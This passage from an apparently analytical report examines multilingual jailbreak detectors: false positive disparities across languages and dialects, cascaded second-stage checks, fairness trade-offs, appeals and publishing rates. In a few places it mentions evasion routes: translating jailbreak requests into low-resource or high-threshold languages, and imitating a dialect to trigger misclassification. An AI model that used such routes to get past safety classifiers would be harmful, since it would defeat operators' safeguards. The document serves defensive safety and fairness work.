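The headline precision of 99.7% comes from the best of the five runs. Even the worst run had fewer false positives than the versions trained on unfiltered translations or without the extra loss, so the filtering and the extra loss probably both help.

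The English-only version had as few false positives as the best run, but only because it flagged almost nothing. Multilingual training helped the detector catch more jailbreaks, a benefit that the false positive rate alone does not show.

JBShield's false positive rate of 70% is weak evidence about activation probes in general. JBShield is the only detector in the table that reads a model's activations, and it flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the jailbreaks, so something about its setup did not suit this test.

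The test is also too small to show that MLJailDe is fair to any one language. With no flags on 30 harmless prompts in each language, the true FPR (α) could still be as high as 9.5%, the value at which (1 − α)^30 = 0.05. Combining the languages adds less than it seems to, because the 330 prompts are the same 30 requests in eleven languages. When Jiang and colleagues left one language out of training and tested on it, the detector flagged no harmless prompts in nine of the ten languages. In Burmese it flagged 2 of 30, consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 22%.

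### A second stage that reads the language

Anthropic's cascade clears nearly everything its probe escalates, so a second stage can remove most false positives. Whether it also removes the disparity depends on how well it reads the language. For harmless requests,

final FPR = (share escalated by the probe) · (share of those that the second stage also flags).

Suppose the probe escalates 5% of harmless English requests and the second stage flags 1% of those, for a final false positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose also that the probe escalates 20% of harmless Amharic requests and the second stage, which performs poorly in Amharic, flags 10% of those, for a final rate of 2%. The second stage has then increased the disparity from fourfold to fortyfold.

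The toxicity ensemble of Halevy and colleagues avoided this by using a second classifier trained on the dialect. A general guard model may not do as well. Llama Guard 4, for example, flags so many harmless Tamil prompts that it would not reliably identify a probe's false positives in Tamil. An operator should therefore test the second stage in each language on harmless prompts that the probe has already flagged, because its average performance over all prompts could be much better.

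Another option is to translate the flagged request into English and check the translation. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* cites work by Bell and colleagues in which translating text before classifying its toxicity worked better than direct multilingual classification, especially in low-resource languages. Any translation errors would carry over into the second stage, and each check would require an extra model call. Only escalated requests would need translating, so the extra computation might be acceptable.

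### More misses in the same community

Raising the threshold for one language reduces false positives in that language but also lets more attacks through. Those attacks may harm the same people who benefit from fewer wrongful blocks, for example through scams written in their language. Attackers from elsewhere can also translate their requests into the language with the highest threshold.

The trade-off is worse when the probe is poor at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. With the illustrative bell curves from earlier and the AUROCs that Balani and Panda measured on Qwen, thresholds that treat harmless users equally, with a 1% FPR in both languages, would catch about 94% of harmful prompts in English but only 11% in Swahili.

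### The trouble with dialect labels

Any remedy that treats dialects differently when a message arrives has to identify the dialect first. Language identifiers struggle with short AAE messages, and a mistake can affect safety as well as fairness. Halevy and colleagues found that their dialect model misclassified three toxic tweets as AAE, including a racist attack on Haitians. The general classifier had caught at least two of the three, but the specialised one let them through. An attacker who knew how the system worked could cause such mistakes deliberately by imitating a dialect.

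A dialect label is also sensitive information. A system that guesses whether a user writes African American English (AAE) is in effect guessing the user's race and then applying a different rule. Users may object to that even when the rule is more lenient.

Remedies that use dialect labels only during training avoid most of these problems. Xia and colleagues' adversarial training, corrected labels and additional harmless examples all leave one detector with one threshold, so the operator never has to classify a user. Errors in the dialect labels make the remedy less effective, but the detector does not use those labels when it screens a message.

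### Equal false positive rates and equal precision

A developer who wants to treat languages equally has to choose a definition of fairness, because several reasonable definitions conflict when languages have different shares of harmful requests. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in 2016 and 2017 for groups with different base rates.

Chouldechova's version follows from the definition of precision. If π is the share of requests in a language that are harmful, P the precision and m the miss rate, then

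FPR = π / (1 − π) · (1 − P) / P · (1 − m).

If two languages have the same precision and the same miss rate but different values of π, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a detector that makes no errors. If their precision and false positive rates are equal instead, their miss rates must differ, often by a lot.

Suppose 0.1% of English requests and 1% of Amharic requests are harmful, because attackers translate their prompts into Amharic. With a miss rate of 20% and an FPR of 1% in both languages, a flag is correct 7% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Amharic. If flags in Amharic were also correct only 7% of the time and the miss rate stayed the same, the FPR there would be about 10%. A developer could therefore defend a tenfold disparity in FPR by pointing out that flags are equally reliable in both languages.

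Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm in every language, then the average score for harmless prompts and the average score for harmful prompts can't both stay the same from one language to another, unless every language has the same share of harmful prompts or the predictions are perfect.

Equal precision matters to the staff who review flags, because it means that the same share of flags is correct in each language. The FPR is more relevant to a person with a harmless question, because it does not depend on how many attackers use the same language, which a speaker of Amharic cannot control. The theorems do not determine which measure to equalize, but they do mean that a claim of equal treatment should name the measure.

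### Notice, appeals and published rates

Some remedies reduce the harm of a false positive without changing the detector. Telling users that an automated check has blocked their request lets them rephrase it or complain, whereas an unexplained error may look like a fault in the product. The notice should be in the user's language, since the people most affected may read English poorly.

Appealing a false positive helps only if the reviewer can read the request in its original language or dialect. OpenAI already accepts appeals through its support staff, but a reviewer who relies on machine translation may repeat the detector's mistake. If users agree to this use of their messages, successful appeals also give the developer real hard negatives (harmless requests that are easily mistaken for jailbreaks) in the languages where it has the fewest.

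The number of appeals is a poor measure of the disparity. If 10% of wrongly blocked English speakers appeal and only 2% of wrongly blocked Yoruba speakers do, comparing successful appeals will make the Yoruba false positive rate look five times too low relative to the English rate.

Operators can also change the consequences of repeated flags. If they review or suspend accounts after several flags, they could ignore flags in languages where they have not measured the false positive rate, or have someone who reads the language confirm those flags first. The first option makes it somewhat easier for attackers to avoid review or suspension by using those languages, and the second takes staff time.

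Publishing false positive rates would let outsiders check whether these measures work. A useful table would give the rate for each language at each stage of the detector, at the threshold in use, along with the number of harmless prompts tested. Readers would need that number because 0 flags in 30 prompts is much weaker evidence of a low rate than 0 in 3,000.

Publishing miss rates by language carries more risk than publishing false positive rates, because it would show attackers which language to use. A company could publish the false positive rates and share the miss rates only with outside evaluators, who could then check that a low false positive rate in Yoruba does not mean the detector has stopped working in that language.
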